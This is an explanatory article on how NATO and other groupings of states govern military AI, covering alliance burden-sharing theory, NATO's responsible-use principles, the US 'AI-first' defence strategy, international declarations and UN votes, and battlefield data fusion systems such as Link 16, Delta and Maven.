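# Alliance structures for governing military and strategic AI

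## What allies have to settle when AI becomes a military asset

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from sorting satellite images to selecting targets. States have begun to govern that use together, along with the chips, data centres and software behind it. Some do so through military alliances, others through smaller, single-purpose groups. Their agreements cover matters such as rules of conduct, shared data, joint weapons projects and chip sales.

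The largest of these groups is NATO, whose 32 members include the United States, Canada and most of Europe. At a summit in Ankara on 8 July 2026, NATO's leaders declared, "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models" (NATO, 2026). The cloud is in effect a shared pool of data and computing for the members' forces. "Interoperable" means that different states' forces and systems can exchange information and act together.

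The leaders did not name the models, but most of the candidates come from the United States. American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. In Epoch AI's separate count of large models, more than half are American and a quarter are Chinese, while the whole European Union has 45 and the United Kingdom has 42. In November 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would supply NATO with AI tools for cyber-defence, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. If NATO wants the best models available, its 31 other members will depend on a few American companies.

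### Basic terms

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, whether for logistics, intelligence analysis, targeting or autonomous weapons. Most of it is mundane. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article on multinational operations, describes it as a way to make other equipment work better, such as software Japan planned to use to help its patrol aircraft identify ships. Strategic AI is AI capable enough to shift the balance of power between states, along with the infrastructure that produces it.

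That infrastructure supplies compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. Compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, so their step in the supply chain is a chokepoint, where a few suppliers can deny others access. Governments can exploit a chokepoint through export controls, which require companies to get permission before sending goods, software or knowledge to foreigners.

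A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Customers of the leading American developers normally do not have the weights. They send requests to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the developer can cut off their access.

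An alliance is a standing commitment between states to support one another's security, usually by treaty. Under Article 5 of NATO's Washington Treaty, for example, an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. A coalition is a looser group that cooperates without that obligation. More than three dozen countries joined the American coalition in the Iraq war of 2003, and joining gave them no duty to defend one another afterwards. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will strain coalitions more than alliances, because coalitions often lack the institutions that allies build over decades.

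### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies fear both abandonment and entrapment, and easing one fear tends to worsen the other. Abandonment is an ally's failure to help when help is due. Entrapment is being drawn into an ally's conflict over interests one shares only partly or not at all. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) credits the two concepts to Michael Mandelbaum and analyses the tension between them. A firm promise reassures the ally, but it may also make the ally more aggressive, and it closes off the promiser's other options. A vague promise preserves bargaining power over the ally and leaves the ally unsure how far to rely on it.

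The war with Iran in 2026 brought out both fears inside NATO. The German broadcaster DW reported that Spain, Italy and France refused to let American aircraft use their bases or airspace to attack Iran. States do this when they want no part in someone else's war. The Pentagon took the refusals as a failure of support. An internal email, which an American official described to Reuters, listed suspending Spain from NATO among the possible penalties.

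*Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the research on entrapment and found no identified case in which the United States went to war for an ally emboldened by the American commitment. It did conclude that worries about American reputation, or a willingness to adopt allies' interests, helped to bring the country into the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. These findings concern a strong state and its weaker partners. Spain was the weaker partner, as is any small ally that hosts a large one's bases or data centres.

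What allies agree to depends largely on how much each needs the others. In the Cold War, as Snyder observed, NATO's European members relied directly on American help, while the United States needed them only indirectly, to contain Soviet power. AI adds another kind of dependence. An ally whose cyber-defence runs on an American model can lose that protection overnight, even if no American troops leave. The obvious remedy is an access guarantee, a commitment that the ally will keep the use of specified models, chips or data centres, including in a crisis. But a supplier that gives this guarantee may later see its models used in a war it opposes.

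AI could also directly worsen the old fears. It speeds up operations, which leaves allies less time to consult before someone has to decide whether to shoot. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* adds that an adversary could circulate faked videos of leaders disowning the alliance.

### Who pays, and what outsiders can be denied

Allies also quarrel about money. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) showed that allies can contribute unequally without any of them acting in bad faith. They treated an alliance's defence as a public good, which means that once it exists, every member benefits and one member's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

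Their model has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs. Suppose that on its own Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy 40. As allies, each also benefits from what the other buys. If both kept buying that much, they would have 140 units, and neither would think the last ones worth the price. Big Atlantis therefore cuts back until the total is 100. Little Atlantis wants no more than 40 and already has 100, so it buys none, and its ally pays for everything. The result is less extreme once the model accounts for free protection making a country richer, and for the country spending some of that gain on more defence. Little Atlantis then pays something, though still less than its proportional share. The total also falls short of what would be best for the two together, because each counts only its own benefit.

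NATO's figures for 1964 roughly fit this. The United States spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence, while Luxembourg, the smallest economy in the table, spent 1.7 percent. Portugal, the second smallest, is an exception. It spent 7.7 percent, a larger share than Britain or France, but it was fighting colonial wars in Africa that served Portugal alone.

Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, distinguish the parts of defence that allies share automatically from those that a country gets only by paying for them. Nuclear deterrence is close to a pure public good, because a believable threat of retaliation can protect eighteen allies as well as fifteen. Conventional troops are not, because soldiers guarding one stretch of border can't guard another. The more a country's security depends on things it must buy for itself, the less it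 can free-ride on its allies. Sandler and Murdoch found no evidence that large allies bore a disproportionate share of the burden in 1990–99, but they expected the imbalance to return.

NATO's members promised in 2025 to raise defence and security-related spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, and European members and Canada increased their core defence investment by more than $139 billion that year. But President Trump was still complaining about how the allies share the burden around the time of the Ankara summit, according to Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026).

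AI provides some benefits that reach every ally and others that a supplier can withhold. When one ally finds and repairs a flaw in software that all of them run, they are all safer, so a small member may as well wait for a large one to do the work. But the supplier of a frontier model can withhold a licence from those who do not pay. Economists call a benefit a club good if members share it and can exclude outsiders, as with a toll bridge.

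Clubs of this kind have a best size, because each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but adds to the crowding. Suppose four states split the price of a $10 billion data centre equally. A fifth member would cut each share from $2.5 billion to $2 billion, so the four gain by admitting it if the longer wait for chips costs each of them less than $500 million. The theory fits compute well, because a chip running one ally's job cannot run another's at the same time. Model weights are a poor fit, because an extra copy costs almost nothing and doesn't slow anyone else's work, while a single leaked copy can end the club's power to exclude others.

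### Five design questions

These ideas explain what states want from an arrangement and why they fall out over it. They say less about what to write into the agreement. In 2001 the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, proposed five questions for comparing institutions of any kind:

- Who belongs?
- Which issues does the agreement cover?
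- How far do members hand tasks to a central body?
- Who controls decisions?
- How do the terms adapt when circumstances change?

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, assume that states choose their answers to these five questions deliberately, to solve particular problems of cooperation. When they tested their predictions against eight case studies, from fields such as trade, aviation and the treatment of prisoners of war, nearly 70 percent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 percent strongly negative. AI makes each of the five questions harder.

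Allies have to settle who can be a member. NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe was bitterly contested, but every candidate was a state. Frontier models are owned by companies, and Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that there are few of them. These companies work under contracts and can leave. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video with AI, after its employees protested. An ally could lose a capability this way without any government wanting that to happen.

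Allies also have to settle how to treat members with little AI of their own. In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many allies had few precision-guided weapons, so a handful of the others carried out the campaign. AI could divide an alliance in the same way. Some of the members that lag behind will be middle powers, states other than the United States and China with substantial economic or technical weight, and they may have data, electricity or chip-making equipment to offer instead. Expelling members that break the rules is unlikely to help much. Koremenos and colleagues expected exclusion to work as enforcement, but all three case studies that examined the idea contradicted it.

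The scope of an agreement on military AI is hard to define because a general model has no fixed use. An arms treaty can list missiles by type and range, but the same AI model can draft supply schedules and pick out targets. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish horizontal rules, which span many uses of AI, from vertical rules, which deal with a single application such as autonomous weapons. Horizontal rules risk being too general to guide any particular use, while vertical ones don't cover new uses of the same model. An agreement's scope can also include incentives. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and access to compute could serve as a similar inducement.

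A central body can be useful without having power over anyone. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, collects its members' payment statistics so that each government doesn't have to gather the others' figures. For AI, the natural central tasks are pooling data, hosting models and verifying that the parties keep to the agreement. Hosting models is dangerous because they are easy to copy, and a single successful theft can't be undone. Giving every member its own copy is probably worse, since the weights are then only as safe as the most careless ministry keeps them. Pooling data is also risky, as *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* warns, because an enemy could plant false data in one ally's poorly guarded network and so corrupt systems across the alliance.

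Koremenos and colleagues discuss control mainly in terms of voting. The United Nations General Assembly gives every state one vote, the permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes, and the IMF gives more votes to the economies that contribute more capital. A dominant supplier can make the voting rule almost irrelevant. NATO decides by consensus, so Luxembourg formally has as much say as the United States. But if the model on the alliance's cloud is American, the United States would have a veto that no treaty gives it, because Washington could restrict the model through export controls and the developer could alter or withdraw it, and a NATO vote would not reverse either decision.

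Allies can make an agreement flexible with an escape clause, which lets a member suspend a duty in special circumstances while the rest of the agreement stands, or a sunset clause, which ends the agreement on a set date unless members renegotiate it. Commodity agreements typically ran for five to seven years, which is a very long time in AI. Chinese developers are seven months behind on average, so a text that names a particular model, or treats a fixed level of capability as the frontier, could be out of date before parliaments ratify it. All five case studies that examined the question found that agreements are more flexible when the future is more uncertain, which favours short terms and technical annexes that officials can revise. But allies that depend on another member for compute will object to an escape clause for that supplier, because it gives the supplier advance permission to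 abandon them.

### Existing arrangements

Of the main current arrangements, only NATO includes a duty of mutual defence. The rest are coalitions, even if their members are allies under another treaty.

| Arrangement | Purpose | Members | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | Collective defence, now with plans for a shared cloud and AI models | 32 states in Europe and North America | Treaty with a duty of mutual defence |
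| AUKUS | Nuclear-powered submarines for Australia; joint work on advanced military technology, including AI | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Political partnership, with binding agreements on submarine technology |
| Five Eyes | Intelligence sharing | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Agreements between intelligence agencies |
| Military AI declarations | Common principles for responsible military use of AI | Dozens of states; the list differs by declaration | Not legally binding |
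| Pax Silica | Secure supply chains for chips and AI | United States and partners, among them Japan and South Korea | Political declaration, not legally binding |

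## Common rules for military AI: NATO principles, political declarations and UN resolutions

States have agreed on many principles for military AI, nearly all of them voluntary. A voluntary principle doesn't constrain a weapon or a staff tool until it is made more specific, which normally takes four steps. A defence ministry writes the principle into its policy, and its lawyers review whether a given system would be lawful to use. Engineers then test the system against a standard. Finally, purchasing officials put the requirement into a contract, so that a supplier who ignores it loses the sale.

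### NATO's six principles

NATO's members adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. The principles cover every kind of AI that NATO or its members develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law, including the law of war and human rights law where they apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must use AI with appropriate care, and a human must be clearly responsible.
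- Explainability and traceability: AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and there must be ways to review and validate it.
- Reliability: each application must have well-defined uses, and testing for those uses must continue throughout its life.
- Governability: operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

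None of this is a treaty obligation. NATO describes its principles as a baseline for members, some of which already had their own. The principles do not change members' existing legal duties.

The members revised the strategy in July 2024, by which time ChatGPT had made generative AI a military concern. They kept the six principles and focused on how to apply them, through an alliance-wide testing system, assessment templates, and commitments on AI in NATO's process for planning its members' forces. At first NATO released only a summary to the public, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The summary shows that the work was still at an early stage, because three years after members had promised to test their AI, NATO still needed to know more about the skilled testers, laboratories and certification bodies available to it.

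NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups, DIANA, has more than a hundred accredited testing centres, according to *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026). The centres need an agreed standard to test against, and writing one is a main task of NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. Each member country nominates one person to the board, from government, a university, a company or a civil society group. The board also circulates good practice, but it cannot stop a member from fielding any AI system. The leaders of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the six principles.

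### Where traceability stops

Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a system produced a particular result. If an AI tool mistakenly marks a school as an ammunition store, good records let investigators find the image the tool used, the version of the model, the data behind it and the officer who accepted the result, when they might otherwise learn only that the tool was wrong.

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. States that endorse it agree that their defence personnel should be able to audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind their military AI. But each state promises this only to its own personnel, so an ally that borrows an American system gains no right under the declaration to inspect how the developer built it.

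Traceability usually makes it into national policy. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), the Pentagon adopted it in 2020 as one of five ethical principles, and Britain and India later published similar lists. China has issued only a more general position paper. Mishra and colleagues expect the four countries to apply the same terms quite differently.

Legal review is a weaker check than it sounds. Lawyers ask whether forces can use a weapon within the law of war, so a weapon with poor records may well pass. A tool that ranks intelligence reports may not count as a weapon, even if officers use its rankings to choose targets.

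The test standard is the step most often missing. In February 2023 the review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, meant to turn the principles, including traceability, into "concrete checks and balances". NATO (2023) expected to complete the standard by the end of that year, but it does not appear to have published one.

Even a finished standard would have limited reach. It would certify how a team developed a system, not how well the system performs. NATO's own agencies and commands would have to comply, but member states "may choose" to use the board's tools. Because members own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, the standard would be optional for most of its arsenal.

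Testing is also difficult. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) points out that operators regularly surprise designers by how they use equipment, or by not using it. A log that recorded every step the software took, but not what the operator did with the result, would help little in the school case.

More than four years after NATO adopted the principle, its deputy intelligence chief, Major General Paul Lynch, was still listing basic questions about AI-processed intelligence: whose model to use, what data it was trained on and what assumptions were documented. According to Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026), he told an industry audience that the answers depended on whether NATO applied its usual rigour to AI before the technology got ahead of its rules.

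### Buying for speed

Purchasing is the last step and has the most force, because suppliers want the money. The United States has begun to use it to make its armed forces adopt AI faster. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, signed a strategy for an "AI-first" force. The strategy requires the newest commercial models to reach American forces within 30 days of public release, and makes meeting that deadline a primary criterion when the department buys models (Department of War, 2026).

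Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove where they slow deployment. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

The waiver power matters for traceability because the Pentagon's 2020 principles are departmental policy. A secretary can revise them in a memo, and the board could waive requirements that rest on them alone. Principles written into law are safer, since the board could not waive an act of Congress. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, the armed services committees of both chambers put provisions on AI governance and model assessment into their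 versions of the 2026 defence bill.

The strategy does require suppliers to provide enough documentation for another company to connect its own components without the supplier's help. This makes it easier to replace a supplier quickly, but an investigator couldn't use the documentation to find out why a model picked out a school.

Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, which would stop suppliers from adding their own restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous targeting and mass surveillance. The government banned the company's products and designated it a supply chain risk, yet American forces used Claude in their strikes on Iran, according to Ariga's commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, *Racing Ahead, Falling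 Apart* (2026).

Ariga treats the strategy as the clearest case of what she calls a "capability acceleration" logic, which measures success by speed, scale and adoption. She contrasts this with a "responsible use" logic, which emphasises legal compliance, safeguards and shared norms before adoption. The first operates inside defence ministries over weeks, while the second operates in multilateral meetings over years. She finds that supporters of the two increasingly fail to engage with each other's arguments.

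Allies of the United States need compatible systems to fight alongside American forces, and these systems come with American update schedules. If an ally spends six months reviewing a new model, starting on the day of its release, American forces should have had the model for five months by the time the review ends, and the developer may already have replaced it. The ally can skip its review or run an older model that doesn't match the American one. Ariga warns that allies could deploy systems that never passed the safeguards they publicly support.

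Her division is less clear within NATO. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), the members agreed in 2025 on a plan to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months. One of the plan's aims is to help them "accept risk". The same page presents the six principles as current policy. The allies also want speed, but their timetable leaves more room for review.

American doctrine is moving in the same direction as American purchasing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting guidance in which it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates the action under current practice, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The guidance states a need for ethical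 guidelines but doesn't supply them. By December the department was setting deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Declarations and summits

The United States used to lead the effort to write common rules. In September 2020 the Pentagon started the AI Partnership for Defense with officials from twelve other countries, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea. The group later grew to sixteen. Its members share their experience of putting AI into service, including how to apply ethical principles. Joining creates no legal duty. It is unclear whether the group is still active.

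The Political Declaration, which the United States unveiled in February 2023, drew wider support. It had 32 endorsers by 1 November, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Less than two weeks later it had 45, including most of the leading American allies but not China, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. By March 2024 it had 54.

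States that endorse the declaration agree to ten measures, including legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, training, lifelong testing and the ability to switch systems off. They also agree to publish "appropriate information" about how they have carried out these measures. The declaration is not legally binding, and no one is assigned to check compliance.

The declaration's members met in Washington in March 2024 and planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Two years later, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn described the declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggested that someone else take it over.

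The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. Middle powers run the summits, and companies, academics and campaigners attend alongside governments. About sixty countries endorsed each of the first two outcome documents, from The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both, but China endorsed only the first.

The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 endorsed the outcome document, not including the United States or China. Like its predecessors, the document is non-binding, but it is more practical. REAIM (2026) invites states to keep audit trails throughout a system's life, report incidents, build testing into procurement and put a named official in charge of responsible AI. Governments may also share information about their oversight and exchange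 visits, where national security allows.

Attendees gave three reasons for the low number of signatories, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Some governments did not want to sign joint texts while relations between Washington and Europe were so uncertain. Others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, said Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while their adversaries do not.

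Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate in A Coruña said weapons should always remain under human control and the UN should play its due role. It also cites a Beijing Daily reporter who gave blunter reasons for not signing, arguing that "responsible use" is vague and that the rules could lock in the advantage of the countries that moved first.

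The list of endorsers has since grown to 45, including 24 of NATO's 32 members (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026). All NATO members accept the alliance's six principles, but eight have not endorsed the more detailed declaration: the United States, which is the main supplier of frontier models, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia.

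### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

The UN General Assembly can recommend rules for military AI but cannot impose them. Its votes show where governments stand. In November 2023 its disarmament committee voted 164 to 5 to approve its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted in favour.

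American support had limits. The full UN General Assembly passed a second resolution in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3, but it only set up consultations. A small number of states, notably the United States, had vigorously opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

In late 2025 the United States voted against even a modest step. The assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Its main practical effect was to convene informal exchanges in Geneva. The other opponents were Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No other NATO member voted no or abstained, and neither did China. (Britain and France did join the United States in opposing a separate text on AI in nuclear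 command.)

A binding treaty could come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision.

Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", as quoted in Anews'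 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, relaying the Guardian's account, reports that Russia led the resistance and that diplomats said it obstructed the talks in bad faith while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. China was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. American allies were divided. Belgium had co-sponsored the treaty proposal, while Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea argued for a non-binding agreement.

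| Text or meeting | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Sponsor | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | For | Abstained |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN vote on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | Against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
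| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Geneva review conference, 2026 | Consensus on a two-year mandate | Opposed a binding mandate | Open to a new protocol |

China may be less open to a treaty than its record suggests. A government that expects Russia or the United States to block a treaty can express support for one without expecting to be bound by it.

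### The European Union's exemption

The European Union's AI Act makes traceability a legal duty for high-risk civilian systems. *From Principles to Practice* (2024) explains that these systems need comprehensive documentation of their development, deployment and operation. The act exempts defence and national security, a gap that Pearson cites in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* as typical of AI regulation.

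The EU AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or security purposes. A company that sells image-analysis software to police forces may have to give regulators a full technical file, while a version built solely for an army falls outside the act. Twenty-three of the EU's 27 members also belong to NATO, whose principles cover the army's version but are voluntary. Neither organisation sets a binding traceability rule for a European soldier's AI tool, so whether one applies depends on national law and the contract.

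According to the GLOBSEC US Foundation, NATO puts interoperability first, while the EU cares more about technological sovereignty and its own industry. The foundation sees "unmanaged decoupling" of their defence AI as the main risk. If each organisation develops its own tests and paperwork, a supplier approved by one might still have to start again with the other. The foundation proposes "responsibility by design" as a common baseline. Most European allies have already endorsed nearly the same phrase in the A Coruña text, but the United States has not.

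### Whether voluntary rules matter

Supporters of voluntary texts can point to how widely the wording has spread. The Pentagon's 2020 principles included a way to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. NATO adopted the same idea in 2021, and the Political Declaration extended it to dozens of other states. Suppliers now use the language too. When OpenAI announced its cyber-defence work with NATO in November 2026, it described itself as "fully committed" to the alliance's principles, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. NATO's buyers could hold the company to that statement, though a contract term would be a much stronger commitment.

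Horowitz and Kahn add that armed forces want practical advice on using AI safely, and that REAIM has linked them with diplomats who mainly want restrictions. Their point is fair for the near term, since armies are fielding these systems now and any treaty from the new Geneva mandate would come after 2028.

Critics see voluntary texts as a way to avoid obligations, and there is evidence for this view too. In 2024 the United States promoted its own declaration while opposing a mandate for treaty negotiations, and in Geneva several of its allies asked for a non-binding agreement when a binding one was under discussion. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

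The criticism is only partly convincing. In Geneva, where talks run by consensus, Russia could have blocked a treaty whether or not any voluntary text existed. The criticism applies better to a treaty negotiated outside that system, like the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Whether Britain, France and Germany joined such a treaty would matter a lot, and a respectable voluntary alternative makes it easier for them to stay out.

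The refusals in A Coruña also suggest that governments think signing these texts has consequences. Otherwise more of them would presumably have signed, and Afina's remark implies that some held back because the document had become more specific. But the American case shows that a principle can constrain very little once the government that wrote it changes its mind. The Pentagon adopted traceability in 2020 and spread it through NATO and the declaration, but in 2026 a single memo allowed many of the requirements built on it to be waived.

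Principles are harder to drop when access to shared resources depends on them. Ariga proposes that the members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, make auditability, testing, documentation and incident reporting conditions for shared compute and joint projects. She thinks the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have the leverage to ask for these conditions because the United States needs their equipment and manufacturing. But the United States would have to agree to conditions much like those it treats as blockers in its defence strategy.

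## Sharing battlefield data and AI systems within NATO

NATO's six principles apply to how each member uses AI. To use AI together, members also have to share the data their sensors collect, but they keep much of it secret even from one another.

When a drone crosses a border, a microphone in one country may detect it while only the neighbouring country is in a position to shoot it down. *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Brigadier Chris Gent, a NATO staff officer, asks what happens to the raw data in such a case, who processes it, how it reaches the neighbour and how fast anyone can respond. Including the decisions about secrecy, the process has six steps.

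### From a sensor to a decision

| Step | In the drone example | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A microphone records an engine noise | The state that owns the microphone |
| Classification | Staff or software label the recording with a level of secrecy | The same state |
| Release | The recording, or part of it, goes to chosen allies | The same state |
| Fusion | Software combines it with the neighbour's radar data | Whoever runs the shared network, such as a NATO command |
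| AI analysis | A model estimates whether the object is a drone and suggests responses | The headquarters using the model, within any limits the supplier sets |
| Human decision | A commander orders a shot or holds fire | The state whose airspace it is, or a NATO commander if governments have delegated the power |

A state can stop the process at any of the first three steps, and its allies may never learn that it had something to share.

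According to Grosswald's commentary *NATO's Sentry Triad*, defending airspace was a national responsibility until September 2025, when a NATO operation called Eastern Sentry introduced a common framework for decisions to open fire on the eastern flank. But the 32 members still have not agreed in advance who may order a shot.

### What Link 16 leaves out

NATO forces already exchange data over Link 16, a secure network that carries fairly limited information, such as the positions of friendly units and targets. A frigate or a Patriot air-defence battery first turns its radar echoes (plots) into confirmed targets (tracks), then shares only the tracks. According to the think tank ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal*, raw data would have overwhelmed the computers of the 1990s, when engineers developed the network.

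The drawback is that each system discards as clutter any echo it cannot confidently identify, even though several such echoes from different places might together have revealed a target.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the odds that a real drone is at a given spot are 1 to 50. Suppose also that a faint echo is ten times as likely if a drone is there as if it isn't, so that each echo multiplies the odds by 10. After one echo the odds are 10 to 50, or a probability of about 17 percent. That is too low to confirm a target, so the sensor discards the echo. If three sensors each pick up a faint echo, all three discard it, and Link 16 carries nothing. Now suppose that software combines the three echoes before anyone discards them:

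1/50 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20

The odds are now 20 to 1, which is a probability of about 95 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors err independently. Three similar radars could all pick up the same flock of birds, and the second and third echoes would then add very little. A radar, a microphone and a camera are a better combination because few things fool all three.

Raw data is also harder to release than a track because it can reveal to an enemy how faint a target a radar can detect. The data that would gain most from fusion is therefore likely to be the data that states least want to share.

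Incompatible formats are proving easier to deal with. In November 2026, American and Romanian personnel took four days to combine three radars from different manufacturers into a single air picture without modifying the equipment, according to UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank*. One radar locates enemy artillery, and its data could now also help counter drones. But the picture was for one country, and combining data across a border is harder.

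At a June test in Wiesbaden, Germany, engineers took in Lithuanian radar data and sent it to equipment that Finnish platoon leaders would use, all within a week, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. They used a network that the US Army built as the "digital backbone" of NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative. Six other countries had joined it by the end of the test. Participants compared existing arrangements to a telephone switchboard, with a separate connection for each pair of systems. Linking 32 systems that way takes 496 connections, whereas a network with a common entry point, like this one, takes 32. So far, the network is only for tests and exercises. NATO planned to use it by the end of 2026 for its first trial in which one member fires using another member's sensor data.

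### Delta

Ukraine's Delta system already merges satellite images, radar and drone reconnaissance into one picture for all the country's armed forces, whichever service or manufacturer the equipment comes from. Commanders use it to direct artillery and drone strikes, run air defence and evacuate the wounded. ECFR considers it the only system of its kind in Europe with a single architecture across a country's forces.

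Delta has cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from about 72 hours to about two minutes, according to a Ukrainian deputy defence minister cited in the Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?*. American officers say that Ukraine's use of real-time data inspired the eastern-flank network, but that the network is not a copy of Delta.

Delta's two minutes is an unfair standard for NATO because Delta serves only one state. That state's government owns the sensors and commands the guns, so its officers can share sensor data without a foreign government's permission. NATO could have equally good software and still be much slower.

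### The Maven Smart System

NATO's closest equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The alliance bought it from the American software company Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after defining what it needed, according to Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026). NATO's operational command, quoted by Janes, said Maven can draw data from older command systems and other companies' applications that could not previously share it.

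At NATO's headquarters, Maven tracks troops on the eastern flank, detects Russian movements, finds gaps in the defences and recommends which units to move. In a war it would also help choose targets. Work that used to take many hours can take minutes, according to Forsal's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, which draws on reporting in The Times.

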